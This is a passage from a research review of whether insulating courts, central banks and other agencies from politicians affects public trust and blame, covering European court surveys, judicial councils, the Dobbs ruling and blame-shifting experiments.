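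Roth and colleagues also warned that distrust could endanger the ECB's independence, because citizens would press politicians to curb it. The fear is reasonable, and the ECB's own officials have expressed it. Yet for several years most people with an opinion distrusted the ECB, and governments did not change the treaty that guarantees its independence. Changing the treaty requires unanimity, which probably helped protect it, since Greece and Germany would have wanted opposite changes. For the same reason, researchers will probably never get the comparison they need from the ECB, between trust before and after a change in its legal protection while its job stays the same.

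## Comparisons of courts across countries and over time

Courts allow comparisons that central banks do not. The euro countries share one central bank under one treaty, but each has its own courts, and politicians interfere with some of these far more than with others. In a few countries, governments have also brought the courts under political control while pollsters were regularly measuring public trust in them. Judges differ from regulators because they decide only the disputes that others bring and must justify each decision by law. But few officials are better protected from politicians, so if insulation raises trust anywhere, it should raise trust in courts.

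### More independent courts and more trusted courts

People trust courts more in countries where judges are freer from political direction. In the largest comparison, *Public Trust in the European Legal Systems* (2020), Garoupa and Magalhães analysed 322,201 answers from 173 national surveys in 32 European countries, which asked people to rate their trust in the legal system from 0 to 10. For each country and year, they added an index of actual judicial independence from 0 to 1, which combines eight indicators of whether judges can decide as they think right and expect the government to comply.

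Trust was about 0.55 points higher in countries whose courts scored 0.17 higher on this index (one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries), after adjusting for population, wealth and legal tradition. The estimate fell to 0.31 points when Garoupa and Magalhães also adjusted for each person's age, sex, trust in other people and trust in parliament. The first estimate implies that trust is about 2.2 points higher for the most independent courts in the data than for the least independent, and the second implies a difference of about 1.3 points.

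Adjusting for trust in another institution may remove part of the effect, as in the studies of the European Central Bank. If independent courts keep politicians honest and so raise trust in parliament too, the estimate of 0.31 is too low.

Garoupa and Magalhães cite several earlier cross-national studies, including one by Bühlmann and Kunz from 2011, that also found more public confidence in courts that were more independent in practice. Bühlmann and Kunz found more confidence in richer countries too, and all such comparisons have trouble separating the effect of independence from the effects of other differences between countries. Denmark has more independent judges than Ukraine, but it is also richer, less corrupt and better run in most respects, and statistical adjustments are unlikely to cover everything that makes Danes more trusting.

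A stricter method compares each country only with itself. When Garoupa and Magalhães did this, the effect on trust of moving from no independence to complete independence came out as

0.08 + 0.10e

where e is a person's years of education. For somebody with 12 years of education, a typical difference in independence would then change trust by 0.17 × 1.28, or about 0.2 points. But the estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect for most people, and clearly positive only for the most educated. The method may be too strict here, because judicial independence changed little in most countries during those years.

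The researchers also tested accountability, which critics often say independence reduces. They used expert ratings of how often a country removes or disciplines judges for serious misconduct. Countries with independent courts also tended to punish misconduct (the correlation was 0.80), so there was no sign of a general trade-off. Trust was slightly higher where this kind of accountability was stronger, by 0.06 points for a typical difference after all the adjustments, or about a fifth of the figure for independence. An agency can apparently be hard for politicians to direct and still dismiss people who behave badly. The finding doesn't extend to accountability for the content of decisions, which is the kind at issue in the argument about lost control.

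### Who notices

The link with education is more precise than the other European results, and its direction depends on how independent a country's courts are. In the same analysis, each extra year of education changed trust by about −0.07 + 0.10I, where I is the independence of the courts. The effect is zero when I is 0.7. A person with ten more years of education than a neighbour trusts the courts about 0.3 points less in a country where I is 0.4, and about 0.25 points more where it is 0.95. Educated people's trust seems to depend more on whether the courts deserve it.

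Latin America shows much the same pattern. *Public Trust in Latin America's Courts* (De Micheli and Taylor, 2022) combined 211,470 interviews from 18 countries between 2001 and 2016 with a measure of the rule of law that includes judicial independence. A stronger rule of law was associated with more trust in the courts only among people with a university education. For everyone else, satisfaction with democracy and trust in the police were much better predictors of trust in the courts. In one year, the interviews also covered personal experience with the courts. People who felt that a court had treated them unjustly trusted the courts less, while those with a good experience trusted them no more than people who had had no contact with the courts.

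People may notice attacks on the courts more easily than the courts' ordinary quality. When De Micheli and Taylor split their measure into its parts, most had no clear relationship with average trust. The few that did included the absence of purges of judges and the absence of reforms meant to weaken the courts. The researchers tested more than a dozen parts, so one or two of these results could be due to chance, but it makes sense that people would hear about a purge and not about a well-drafted rule on tenure.

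Education is only a rough measure of knowledge. Garoupa and Magalhães point out that educated people also tend to hold more liberal views of democracy, so they may value judicial independence more without knowing more about it. In either case, an average effect on trust can hide a clear response among a minority and almost none among the majority. The designers of a new agency might reasonably care about that minority, which probably includes most of the journalists and lawyers who shape what others hear, but they have little reason to expect insulation alone to win over the general public.

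### When two questions record one attitude

Trust is much more strongly correlated with *perceived* independence. Across 25 European countries, the share of people who think their judges are independent has a correlation of 0.95 with the share who trust the justice system, so each statistically accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in the other. Taken at face value, this would mean that trust in courts depends almost entirely on independence.

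More likely, answers to both questions reflect the same attitude. Most people have little contact with courts and know little about how judges get or lose their jobs. Someone who thinks well of the courts will tend to say yes when asked whether judges are independent and whether they trust them. As van Dijk (2023) notes in *Legitimacy as Expressed versus Legitimacy as Experienced*, legitimacy is an abstract concept that surveys have to measure with simple questions, and respondents may not distinguish between such concepts.

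Averaging makes the problem worse. Suppose that people in each country share a general attitude to the courts, which varies between countries with variance V, and that each answer also contains personal noise with variance σ². If n people answer in each country, the correlation between the national averages for the two questions is

V / (V + σ²/n)

If the attitude varies between countries with a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 50, the correlation between the two answers among individuals is only 225 / (225 + 2,500), or 0.08. With 1,000 respondents per country, the noise nearly cancels out, and the correlation between national averages is 225 / (225 + 2.5), or 0.99. A correlation as high as 0.95 could therefore appear even if respondents' views of judicial independence had no influence on their trust. Trust may also influence those views, because people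 who trust a court for other reasons may conclude that it is independent.

The index used by Garoupa and Magalhães avoids this problem because it doesn't come from the people whose trust they were studying, but it has other problems. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton (2012), in *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence*, compared 13 measures and warned that a timid court can look independent. If judges avoid every case that might anger the government, the government will obey all their rulings, and counting obeyed rulings will overstate the court's independence. They also found that the measures had larger errors in poorer countries. Combining several indicators, as the newer index does, reduces such errors but doesn't remove them.

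Comparing trust in courts with trust in other public bodies provides a check that doesn't require measuring independence. In the same 25 countries around 2019, an average of 50 per cent of people trusted the justice system, more than trusted parliament or the government. But about as many trusted the civil service and local authorities, and 70 per cent trusted the police, who usually answer to a minister. People may trust courts more than politicians largely because the work of courts is less openly partisan, as is the work of tax offices and the police.

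### Councils that shield judges from ministers

Results are much less encouraging for formal independence than for actual independence. The two are at best weakly correlated for courts, and Ríos-Figueroa and Staton found a negative correlation for some measures. A government may write generous guarantees of judicial independence into its constitution and still give judges good reason to fear it.

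Judicial councils are the best test of a formal reform. These bodies, which usually include judges, take over decisions from ministers about appointing, promoting or disciplining judges. The European Union and the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, promoted them heavily, especially in countries that wanted to join. Supporters expected that councils would make courts more independent, and that the public would notice and trust the courts more.

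*Failed Expectations*, by Urbániková and Šipulová, compares trust in the justice system in EU countries with and without judicial councils, using Eurobarometer surveys from 2004 to 2017. Trust averaged 44 per cent in the 19 countries with a council and 54 per cent in the nine without one. Part of this gap exists because most of the formerly communist countries have councils, and people there trust all institutions less. The table therefore separates the 15 older member states from the 13 that joined in 2004 or later.

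| Share who tend to trust | Justice system | Parliament | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older members without a council | 63% | 45% | 44% |
| Older members with a council | 53% | 41% | 36% |
| Newer members without a council | 37% | 24% | 28% |
| Newer members with a council | 36% | 24% | 29% |

Judicial councils made no visible difference to trust in the courts in the newer member states. In the older ones, trust in the courts was 10 points lower in countries with a council than in those without. But trust in the government was also 8 points lower in those countries, and a judicial council can hardly be the reason for that. Most of the gap in trust in the courts probably reflects a wider distrust of public institutions rather than an effect of the councils.

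Distrust may also be why some countries have councils. Urbániková and Šipulová note that governments usually created them in response to a problem, most often political interference with judges, and that there is little reason to reorganise a court system that works well. If so, low trust came before the councils, and finding lower trust in countries with councils would not show that the councils caused it. The researchers could not test this idea because every country with a council except Latvia had created it before the surveys began.

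The newer EU members are slightly better evidence because outside pressure gave them less choice about whether to adopt a judicial council. A country that adopts one in order to join the EU need not have worse courts than a country that doesn't. Trust does not differ between newer members with and without a council, which suggests that councils have little effect on it in either direction. However, only Croatia, Cyprus and the Czech Republic have no council, and three countries are too few for a firm conclusion.

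Countries with judicial councils can also have high trust in their courts. In Verian's *How do EU citizens perceive the independence of their judicial systems?*, a report on a Eurobarometer survey, 53 per cent of people in the EU thought that their judges were independent. The figure was highest in Sweden (86 per cent), Finland, Denmark and the Netherlands. All of these countries except Finland have councils.

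Case histories help explain why councils disappointed their supporters. Urbániková and Šipulová reviewed studies of ten countries and concluded that councils could improve courts that already worked fairly well but seldom repaired bad ones. Judges sometimes captured the council that was supposed to oversee them. Garoupa and Magalhães mention Italy and several eastern European countries, where protection from ministers left judges answering mostly to one another. The same design failure could easily occur in a regulator, because keeping politicians out doesn't guarantee that anyone else will check the quality of its work.

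### Constitutional courts and visible losers

Most court cases involve two parties unknown to the general public. Constitutional courts, however, can strike down a law for the whole country, often at the request of politicians who lost the vote in parliament. Their decisions attract about as much public attention as any court's can, and they leave many people on the losing side.

Navarrete and Castillo Ortiz (2020) predicted that having a separate constitutional court would harm the reputation of judges in general. Their paper, *Constitutional Courts and Citizens’ Perceptions of Judicial Systems in Europe*, used a 2010 survey of 26 countries, 15 of which had such a court. People in those 15 countries were about 15 percentage points less likely than people in the other 11 to think that judges were free from pressure by politicians, after adjusting for the age of the democracy, the independence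 of the lower courts and personal characteristics. They also rated the courts' fairness about half a point lower on a scale from 0 to 10.

The result fits the argument that salient decisions with clear losers reduce trust in an unelected body, but it is weak evidence, because countries have often set up constitutional courts after a dictatorship, when people had good reason to doubt their judges. The researchers tried to account for this and found that the difference disappeared in democracies more than about 80 years old. Very few democracies are that old, and most of those have no constitutional court. Politicians also choose constitutional judges, often in public and along party lines, so people may have been reacting to appointments being too little insulated from politics rather than to judges having too much power.

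### Elected judges in the American states

The American states come closer to a direct test, since they share a legal culture but some elect their judges and others appoint them. People should trust elected judges more if they mainly want control over officials, and appointed judges more if they mainly want impartiality.

The evidence is mixed. Garoupa and Magalhães list Sara Benesh's 2006 comparison of state courts among the studies in which independence was associated with greater confidence. They also cite Wenzel and colleagues, who found that the method of choosing judges affected confidence only among the most educated citizens. That finding matches the later results from Europe and Latin America.

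The political scientist James Gibson reached a different conclusion by following the same people in Kentucky through the judicial elections of 2006. Campaign donations and attack advertisements reduced the courts' legitimacy, as critics of judicial elections had feared, but holding an election increased it by more. Because Gibson observed the same people before and after a campaign, differences between states can't explain the result. His study does not show that Kentuckians would have trusted appointed judges less. Still, it is some of the better evidence that giving voters some control can raise the legitimacy of a body that is supposed to be impartial.

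### What happens when governments take control

Turkey, Hungary and Poland provide something that no study of the Fed or the European Central Bank could, because their governments greatly reduced the independence of the courts while the Eurobarometer was asking about trust. Researchers can compare the change in trust in these countries with the change elsewhere over the same period:

effect = (after − before, where the government attacked the courts) − (after − before, elsewhere)

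Subtracting the change elsewhere removes the effect of anything that affected all of Europe, such as a recession. The method assumes that trust would have moved in parallel without the attacks. Nobody can verify this, but researchers can check whether trust moved in parallel before them.

In this comparison, trust in the courts fell after the attacks. The fall was much clearer among people whose political views were far from the government's. Many people with views closer to the government's still trusted the courts after it had brought them under its control. This is probably the best evidence from any court on the report's main question, because insulation actually changed and people reacted. It favours the view that insulation supports trust, but mainly among people who have reason to fear the government in power.

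A fall in trust when an institution loses its protection from politics also doesn't imply an equal rise when a legislature gives that protection to a new agency. People may react to the public fight over the loss as much as to the loss itself, and an agency insulated from its first day has had no such fight.

### Goodwill and the abortion ruling

Courts regularly make decisions that many people hate, and most of those people still obey them. The usual explanation is underlying goodwill. In 1965 the political scientist David Easton called this goodwill diffuse support, a "reservoir of favorable attitudes" that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. He distinguished it from specific support, which is approval of particular decisions.

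James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira developed the idea in their work on the US Supreme Court. They argue that people who pay attention to the Court also see its robes, formal courtroom and legal language, and learn from these that a court is different from a legislature and deserves more deference. Knowledge of the Court therefore builds goodwill, which helps the Court keep public support after unpopular rulings. They measure this goodwill by asking whether people would abolish the Court or reduce its powers if it kept making decisions that most people disliked. This measure is closer to perceived legitimacy and support for independence than to trust.

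The theory held up in one severe test, *Bush v. Gore* (2000). The Court in effect decided a presidential election by five votes to four, yet surveys found little lasting damage to its standing. The evidence for the theory is weaker outside the United States. De Micheli and Taylor found no general link between education and esteem for the courts in Latin America, and the European results suggest that learning about a bad court doesn't necessarily raise people's esteem for it.

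*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* was a harder test. In that ruling, on 24 June 2022, the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* and ended the constitutional right to abortion it had recognised in 1973. A draft of the opinion had leaked in early May, so the likely outcome was already public when Gallup ran its annual poll on confidence in institutions in the first three weeks of June, before the official ruling.

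| A great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the Supreme Court | June 2021 | June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 30% | 13% |
| Independents | 40% | 25% |
| Republicans | 37% | 39% |
| All adults | 36% | 25% |

The leak can't account for all of the fall in confidence. The Court had already angered many Democrats in September 2021, when it let Texas enforce a ban on most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy. Confidence in many other American institutions fell over the same period, though usually by less. But a general decline would also have lowered Republicans' confidence in the Court, which stayed about the same.

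Republicans' approval of the Court rose after the ruling. In July 2022, 74 per cent of them approved of its performance, compared with 13 per cent of Democrats. Overall approval was 43 per cent, slightly higher than the 40 per cent of September 2021. As with the Fed, the average changed little because large shifts in opposite directions mostly offset each other. The division remained in July 2025, when Gallup found approval of 75 per cent among Republicans and 11 per cent among Democrats.

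Approval is specific support, and the theory allows it to fall. But Gibson, who had spent decades defending the theory, concluded from surveys around the time of the ruling that goodwill had fallen too, and that *Dobbs* had made a sizeable dent in the Court's legitimacy, perhaps the largest on record. He thought this was partly because of the moral weight people attach to abortion. Goodwill can run low if a court relies on it heavily enough, or if the same people lose every time.

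The justices were as insulated in 2023 as in 2021, since they had life tenure and no president could dismiss them for a decision. But the Court's membership had changed after President Trump appointed three justices between 2017 and 2020, and its decisions then changed too. Life tenure protects judges from pressure after they are appointed, but it can't make their appointment look impartial. It also makes each appointment matter more, because the losing side knows it may have to live with the same majority for decades.

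The argument from lost control predicts this reaction when an insulated body makes a prominent decision that creates winners and losers. Democrats lost something they valued and could not vote out those responsible. But the evidence doesn't show that insulation made their reaction worse. Democrats would presumably also have been furious with a Republican Congress that banned abortion, and no survey can compare the two reactions. Insulation also didn't lower trust among the winners, who mostly liked the Court better for a decision that an elected body had not dared to make.

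### Whether people defend independent courts

People may want to keep politicians away from judges, whatever they think of particular judges. Engst and Gschwend tested this in *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence* with an experiment on 11,352 people in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Each person chose six times between two reforms of the country's highest court.

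The reforms varied at random in their content, their proposer and the judges' assessment of them. A reform would let the government name half of the judges, require parliament to reconfirm every judge every three years, let parliament override a ruling with a 75 per cent majority, or give the court more administrative staff. The proposer was the government, one of three parties or a non-partisan committee of legal experts. The judges said that the reform potentially threatened, threatened or definitely threatened their independence.

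People preferred extra staff to every reform that limited independence. Letting the government name half of the judges was the least popular proposal. People were 7 percentage points less likely to choose a parliamentary override than extra staff, but only 3 points less likely to choose regular reconfirmation. The small penalty for reconfirmation is surprising because a judge who needs parliament's approval every three years loses most of the protection of a fixed term. Either people did not see the threat to judges' independence, or they thought an elected parliament was entitled to review the judges. Engst and Gschwend acknowledge that they can't distinguish these explanations with their design.

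Who proposed the reform mattered about as much. The same reform was 7 points less popular when the government proposed it than when legal experts did, and even less popular when a single party did.

Supporters of the government preferred extra staff, even though naming half of the judges would give more power to politicians they liked. They were also less willing to accept a reform when the judges objected strongly. Similarly, in 2024 even people who expected their own candidate to win tended to support the Fed's independence. The researchers defined supporters as the third of respondents who placed themselves closest to the government on an ideological scale, so some of them may have voted for another party.

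The design probably understates the preference for independent courts in one way. Every reform came with a warning from the judges, even the offer of more staff, which was meant to be harmless. The warning would have made that offer look slightly suspicious and narrowed the gap between it and the other reforms.

The experiment overstates how willing people are to defend the courts, because they chose between reforms and could reject one without hurting their party at an election. It therefore doesn't show that voters punish politicians who attack the courts. Engst and Gschwend cite several studies in which party loyalty or an attractive policy often outweighs democratic principle, including experiments where people choose between candidates. Someone can prefer an independent court and still vote for the party that wants to control it, because elections also decide policy on taxes and schools.

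Support for independence was also weakest where courts most needed it. Government supporters in Hungary and Poland, where voters were sharply divided over the government, rejected the plan to name half of the judges less firmly than those in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Ignorance of the courts doesn't explain this, since 70 per cent of Poles and 53 per cent of Hungarians could name the head of their highest court, compared with 24 per cent of Swedes and 21 per cent of the Dutch. Such wide recognition of a chief justice may be a sign that the court is in trouble.

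The judges' warnings had less effect in countries where people trusted the highest court less. For each extra point of average trust on an 11-point scale, the strongest warning reduced support for a reform by about 2 more percentage points among government supporters. This is only a correlation across nine countries, but it suggests that trust and insulation might depend on each other. A distrusted court has more difficulty persuading people that an attack on its independence matters. If the attack succeeds, the experience of Turkey, Hungary and Poland suggests that the government's opponents will trust the court even less.

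## Newspaper studies and experiments on who gets the blame

Courts and central banks often make decisions that elected politicians would rather avoid. Voters may then blame the politicians less, and they may also think worse of the court or bank. These are separate outcomes, but researchers who study blame usually want to know whether governments can escape criticism. They therefore count attacks on ministers or measure support for governing parties, and seldom ask what people think of the agency afterwards.

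Some simple arithmetic shows why success for politicians can mean harm to the agency. Suppose critics make B statements of blame about a policy, and a share s of them target the government. The government then receives

G = sB

statements, and everyone else receives the remaining (1 − s)B. Blame shifting lowers s, and blame obfuscation lowers B. Take 100 statements, 60 of them against the government. If the government's share drops to 30 per cent and the total stays the same, the government receives 30 and the others go from 40 to 70. If the total halves and the share stays the same, the government again receives 30, but the others drop from 40 to 20. The politicians gain equally in both cases, so a study that reports only their gain can't show whether the agency suffered.

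Blame is also different from distrust. A person can blame a central bank for a painful rise in interest rates and still think it acted competently.

### Blame in the press for the euro bailouts

The best evidence of blame shifting comes from newspapers. For *Blame shifting and blame obfuscation*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Zangl and colleagues (2023) searched *The Guardian* and two quality newspapers each from Germany, France and Austria. In 348 articles, they found 424 statements in which politicians, economists, journalists or others held a named body responsible for a contested EU policy. Of these, 201 concerned the rescue of indebted euro countries.

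The study compared two twelve-month periods. In the first, which began in May 2010, the main rescue tools were funds that the euro governments controlled. The ECB took the lead in the second, which began in July 2012, when its president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro.

| Target of the statement | From May 2010 | From July 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| National governments | 69 (62%) | 30 (34%) |
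| ECB | 9 (8%) | 38 (43%) |
| Others | 34 (30%) | 21 (24%) |
| Total | 112 | 89 |

The fall in the total number of blame statements was not statistically significant, but the change in who received the blame was. Governments received 39 fewer blame statements. If the total had stayed at 112, their lower share alone would have accounted for 31 of these, so about four-fifths of the drop came from blame shifting.

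Some of the blame came from politicians with an obvious interest in shifting it. Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister, criticised the ECB's actions as a danger to its own independence. But opposition politicians also blamed the ECB, even though they had strong reasons to blame the government. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues explain this by arguing that blame has to be plausible. Once a dispute becomes public, people learn who is in charge, and a critic who blames a minister for something an independent bank did risks looking foolish or dishonest.

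This explanation is reasonable, but the comparison can't show that independence moved the blame. The ECB was just as independent by law in 2010 as in 2012, but its share of the rescue work changed, and newspapers tend to criticise whoever is acting. The study therefore shows what happened when an insulated body took over a contested task, but not whether a less insulated body in the same role would have received less blame.

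### Less blame for everyone at the sea border

The other 223 statements concerned the control of Europe's sea borders. EU governments first relied on Frontex, the EU's border agency, but from February 2017 they increasingly left the work to a Libyan coastguard, which they supplied with money, equipment and training. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues expected this to reduce blame overall, because journalists and opposition parties watch their own government and its agencies more closely than foreign ones, and foreign bodies usually have to disclose less.

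Statements of blame fell from 164 in the Frontex period to 59 in the Libyan one. The governments' share of the blame fell slightly, from 38 to 31 per cent. Frontex's share fell from 60 to 39 per cent, while Libya's rose from 1 to 31. In the first period, a typical article accused the EU of letting refugees drown. In the second, articles more often described rescues and smugglers' boats without blaming anyone.

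The paper gives two counts of the statements against governments. They fall from 63 to 18 in one passage and from 47 to 15 in another, both drops of about 70 per cent. On the first count, the fall in the total number of statements accounts for 32 of the 45 fewer statements against governments, and the fall in governments' share of that total accounts for only 13. With the bailouts, this split was roughly reversed.

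The Frontex figures also fit poorly with the theory that independence attracts blame. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues describe Frontex as heavily dependent on national governments, which control its budget and policies, so on their theory much of the blame should have stayed with those governments. Yet Frontex received 60 per cent of the blame, more than the highly independent ECB did in 2012 and 2013, and the governments' share was almost as low as it was for the ECB. The two policies differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a separate name and a visible job may draw as much blame as legal independence does.

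Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues acknowledge two main weaknesses. The first is that both crises had eased by the second period. They answer that this should have affected both cases alike, but total blame fell sharply only in the border case, and the shares of blame changed only in the bailout case. This answer is fairly convincing for the bailouts, where the number of newspaper articles stayed about the same, but less so for the border, where the number of articles also fell sharply. Editors may have lost interest because a Libyan force was doing the work, which would be obfuscation, or because the emergency had passed.

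The second weakness is that all three countries studied, Germany, France and Austria, were lending money rather than borrowing it. The researchers lacked the language skills and online archives to include Greek or Italian newspapers. German and French newspapers showed similar patterns and Austrian ones differed slightly, but Greek newspapers could easily have divided the blame differently.

### One experiment on voters, two conclusions

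Blame in newspapers matters to a government mainly if voters act on it. One experiment has tested this for banking supervision, much of which EU governments handed to the EU after the financial crisis. Its results are hard to interpret because Sadeh, Bitton and colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same data in two versions of their paper, *Bank-Supervision in the EU and Blame Attribution in Germany* (January 2025) and *Blame Attribution and Blame Shifting to International Organizations* (April 2025). Neither version appears to have been published in a journal by December 2026.

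In the summer of 2024, the researchers recruited 1,724 adults in Germany through Prolific for a conjoint experiment. Each person saw eleven pairs of imaginary parties, eight of which counted towards the main test. Nine features of each party varied at random, including whether it was in government, its views on the economy and the EU, who had supervised the banks before the election, and who had paid when the government rescued them. Responsibility for supervision ranged in five steps from the federal authority alone to the EU authority alone, and responsibility for the cost from bank owners alone to taxpayers alone. For each pair, participants first said which party they supported, if either, and then had to pick one.

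| | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice analysed | Could reject both parties | Had to pick one |
| What counts as EU supervision | EU mostly or entirely in charge | Any EU role |
| Reported cost of a bailout to governing parties | 12 to 18 per cent | 18 per cent under purely national supervision |
| Reported effect of EU supervision | Makes the loss worse | Reduces the loss by 11 points |

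The January tables support a weaker conclusion than the one the researchers drew. The estimated extra loss under EU supervision was 0.075 with a standard error of 0.053, a difference that could easily be due to chance. EU supervision did seem to make the loss worse among older people and people who placed themselves in a high social class, but these estimates met only a looser standard, under which chance alone would produce such a result up to one time in ten.

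The January figure of 12 to 18 per cent also looks too large, because it seems to consist of raw coefficients from a probit model. In such a model, the probability that someone supports a party is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z adds up the effects of all the features. A feature with coefficient β changes this probability by approximately

φ(z) × β

where φ is the bell curve, whose height never exceeds 0.40. A coefficient of −0.12 therefore lowers support by at most 0.40 × 0.12, or about 5 percentage points, and one of −0.18 by about 7.

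A deeper problem with reading the January result as blame is that parties outside government lost at least as much support from a bailout as parties in government did, although they could hardly be responsible for it. The design probably explains this, because the two parties in each pair were fighting different elections, each with its own economic events. Someone who rejected a party because taxpayers had just paid for a bailout may simply have disliked that situation, whoever was in power.

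The April analysis avoids some of this difficulty. Under purely national supervision, governing parties lost 18.3 points after a bailout and other parties lost nothing, which looks like blame. With any EU role, governing parties lost 6.9 points and other parties 6.7, so voters no longer singled out the government. On this account, the EU's involvement reduced the blame on the government by 11.4 points, the difference between 18.3 and 6.9.

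But the result is fragile. Only a fifth of the profiles had purely national supervision and two-fifths had a party in government, so the 18-point estimate depends on 8 per cent of the profiles (about 2,000 of 25,700). When the researchers required a larger EU role before they counted supervision as European, the effect became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when participants could reject both parties, and it weakened when the researchers left out people who had failed both attention checks at the end. EU supervision seemed to hurt left-wing governments in particular in the January version, but to help them most, by 16 points, in the April version.

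The researchers expected governments to receive less blame the more authority the EU had, but neither version shows a steady decline. In January the researchers themselves argued that letting people reject both parties was more realistic, since voters can stay at home. On balance, the experiment shows that people dislike paying for bank rescues, but it provides little reliable evidence that giving supervision to the EU protects a government from the consequences.

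The experiment is also an imperfect test of insulation. Sadeh and colleagues describe BaFin, Germany's federal supervisor, as independent of the government, so participants were comparing two insulated supervisors at different levels. In the April analysis, the effect was 22 points among people who did not know that BaFin was independent. Perhaps they saw national supervision as the government's work, and would have blamed the government equally little in both cases if they had known more about BaFin.

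### Why voters may not follow the press

The press study and the January analysis could both be right. Statements in newspapers come from ministers, economists, opposition politicians and journalists, who know a good deal about who decides what and often have a reason to say who does. Voters may never read these statements. Sadeh and colleagues cite research by Sara Hobolt and James Tilley, which found that people in Britain held American banks most responsible for the financial crisis, then the British government and then the EU.

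Voters can also express their anger at an independent agency only by voting against politicians. A German who blamed the ECB for bailouts in 2012 could not vote against Mario Draghi, but could vote against the parties that had tolerated the ECB's policy. That person's opinion would count as blame for the ECB in a newspaper study and as a lost vote for the government in an election. Blaming the ECB more also need not mean blaming the government less, since the same voter can hold the ECB responsible for the bailouts and the government responsible for having given the ECB so much power.

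Finally, most votes depend on things other than blame for a bailout. A voter who changes their mind about who caused one may still support the same party because of taxes, immigration or habit. A large shift in blame could therefore change few votes, and an experiment would need a very large sample to detect the effect.

### Blame without insulation

Research in other settings suggests that politicians can avoid blame without giving up control. In experiments using versions of the dictator game, one player divided money with another who had no say. Players who acted through a third person got less blame for an unequal division, even when the third person was in effect powerless. But those experiments inferred blame from reactions to unequal divisions, which some participants may not have thought wrong. Hill (2015), in *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, measured blame directly and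 again found that people could avoid it by delegating to a powerless intermediary.

If this holds for governments, a minister can keep full control of an agency and still shift blame onto it, so blame shifting would not require insulation. That fits the large share of blame that fell on Frontex. But a laboratory game leaves out most of politics, including how well known ministers are and how much time their opponents spend explaining who is really in charge.

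Bertelli and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Heuristics and political accountability in complex governance*, ran online experiments that were closer to real government, with 1,105 American adults. The experiments described loans by the Small Business Administration, which supports small firms, and inspections by the Department of Agriculture. Learning that a programme had failed generally made people less willing to vote for the incumbent politician. Identifying an administrator responsible for the programme tended to shift blame away from the incumbent and make people more willing to vote for that politician. The president can dismiss the head of either agency at will, so neither is insulated. Identifying a responsible official seems to have been enough to shift blame without insulation.

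By contrast, four survey experiments in *Attitudes Toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Miller and Reeves, 2017) found no significant difference in approval between a president who acted directly and one who created a commission, a temporary panel that American presidents appoint to study or handle a problem. This was true whether the commission designed the policy or carried it out. People also did not expect a commission's policies to work better than the president's own.

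The two findings are compatible because Bertelli and Van Ryzin told people that something had gone wrong, while Miller and Reeves asked about the choice to delegate. Delegation can help a politician after a failure even if it brings no benefit when it is announced. A commission that the president has publicly created may also do little to protect the president from blame, since people know it was the president's idea.

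In a survey experiment, 2,277 people in Germany judged mayors and municipal departments when a local service was getting better or worse. They held the departments highly responsible in both cases. They held the mayors less responsible, especially when the service got worse. This need not harm an agency that does well, since it gets credit for success as well as blame for failure. But participants were more inclined to punish than to reward, so a department with equal numbers of successes and failures would probably be punished more than rewarded overall.

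### An independent body for politicians' pay

Raising politicians' pay has unusually clear winners and losers, since politicians gain and nearly everyone else pays a little. Politicians in most countries set their own salaries, so independence should help here if it helps anywhere. Britain and Sweden have handed the decision to separate bodies.

In December 2017, Pedersen and Pedersen (2019), in *Citizen Attitudes on Politicians’ Pay*, surveyed about 2,000 Danes. Four randomly chosen groups read that a commission had proposed either a rise or a cut in the pay of members of parliament, and a fifth group read about no proposal. One description of the commission said that politicians had appointed it and that most of its members were former politicians. The other said that it was completely independent and made up of labour market experts. Both descriptions drew on a real Danish commission,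 most of whose members were former politicians chosen partly for their expertise.

The first two rows of the table give the average support for each proposal, from 0 to 1. The last two give the support that Pedersen and Pedersen's model predicts for people whose trust in politicians was one standard deviation below or above average.

| | Pay rise | Pay cut |
|---|---|---|
| Commission with ties to politicians | 0.25 | 0.68 |
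| Independent commission | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| Person with low trust in politicians | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Person with high trust in politicians | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Independence raised support for a pay rise by 0.05, a statistically significant effect, but most people remained firmly opposed. The difference in support between people with low and high trust in politicians was about four times as large, though trust was not randomly assigned, so other differences between these people could partly explain it. Dislike of economic inequality mattered much less than trust. Danish politicians earn about 1.7 times the average salary, a smaller gap than in most EU countries, and opposition could well be stronger where the gap is wider.

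Pedersen and Pedersen asked separately about trust in politicians' intentions and in their competence, and found no significant differences among the five groups on either. Inattention is unlikely to be the reason, because 82 per cent of participants correctly recalled the size of the proposed change. But the proposals were hypothetical, and a real pay rise might have had more effect.

The most useful result for the design of agencies is that people apparently judged the commission's independence partly by who benefited from its proposal. Participants rated how much politicians in parliament had influenced the proposal. For the independent commission, the average rating was 0.37 when it proposed a cut and 0.56 when it proposed a rise. The description of the commission was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the proposal.

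This is reasonable if they doubted the description, since a body under politicians' influence would be more likely to propose a rise. But it creates a serious problem for any insulated agency whose decisions favour some groups over others, because people are least likely to believe the agency is independent when it sides with a powerful group, which may be when it most needs them to believe it. The Fed likewise seemed more independent to people who had read that its goals benefit all Americans.

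### What the designs measured

Pedersen and Pedersen asked whether people trusted politicians, but not whether they trusted the commission. The other studies of public bodies did not measure trust in those bodies either.

| Study | Measured about politicians | Measured about the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues | Blame in the press | Blame in the press |
| Sadeh and colleagues | Support for governing parties | Nothing |
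| Bertelli and Van Ryzin | Blame and voting intention | Blame only |
| Miller and Reeves | Approval | Expected effectiveness of its policies |
| Pedersen and Pedersen | Trust | Support for its proposal and perceived independence |

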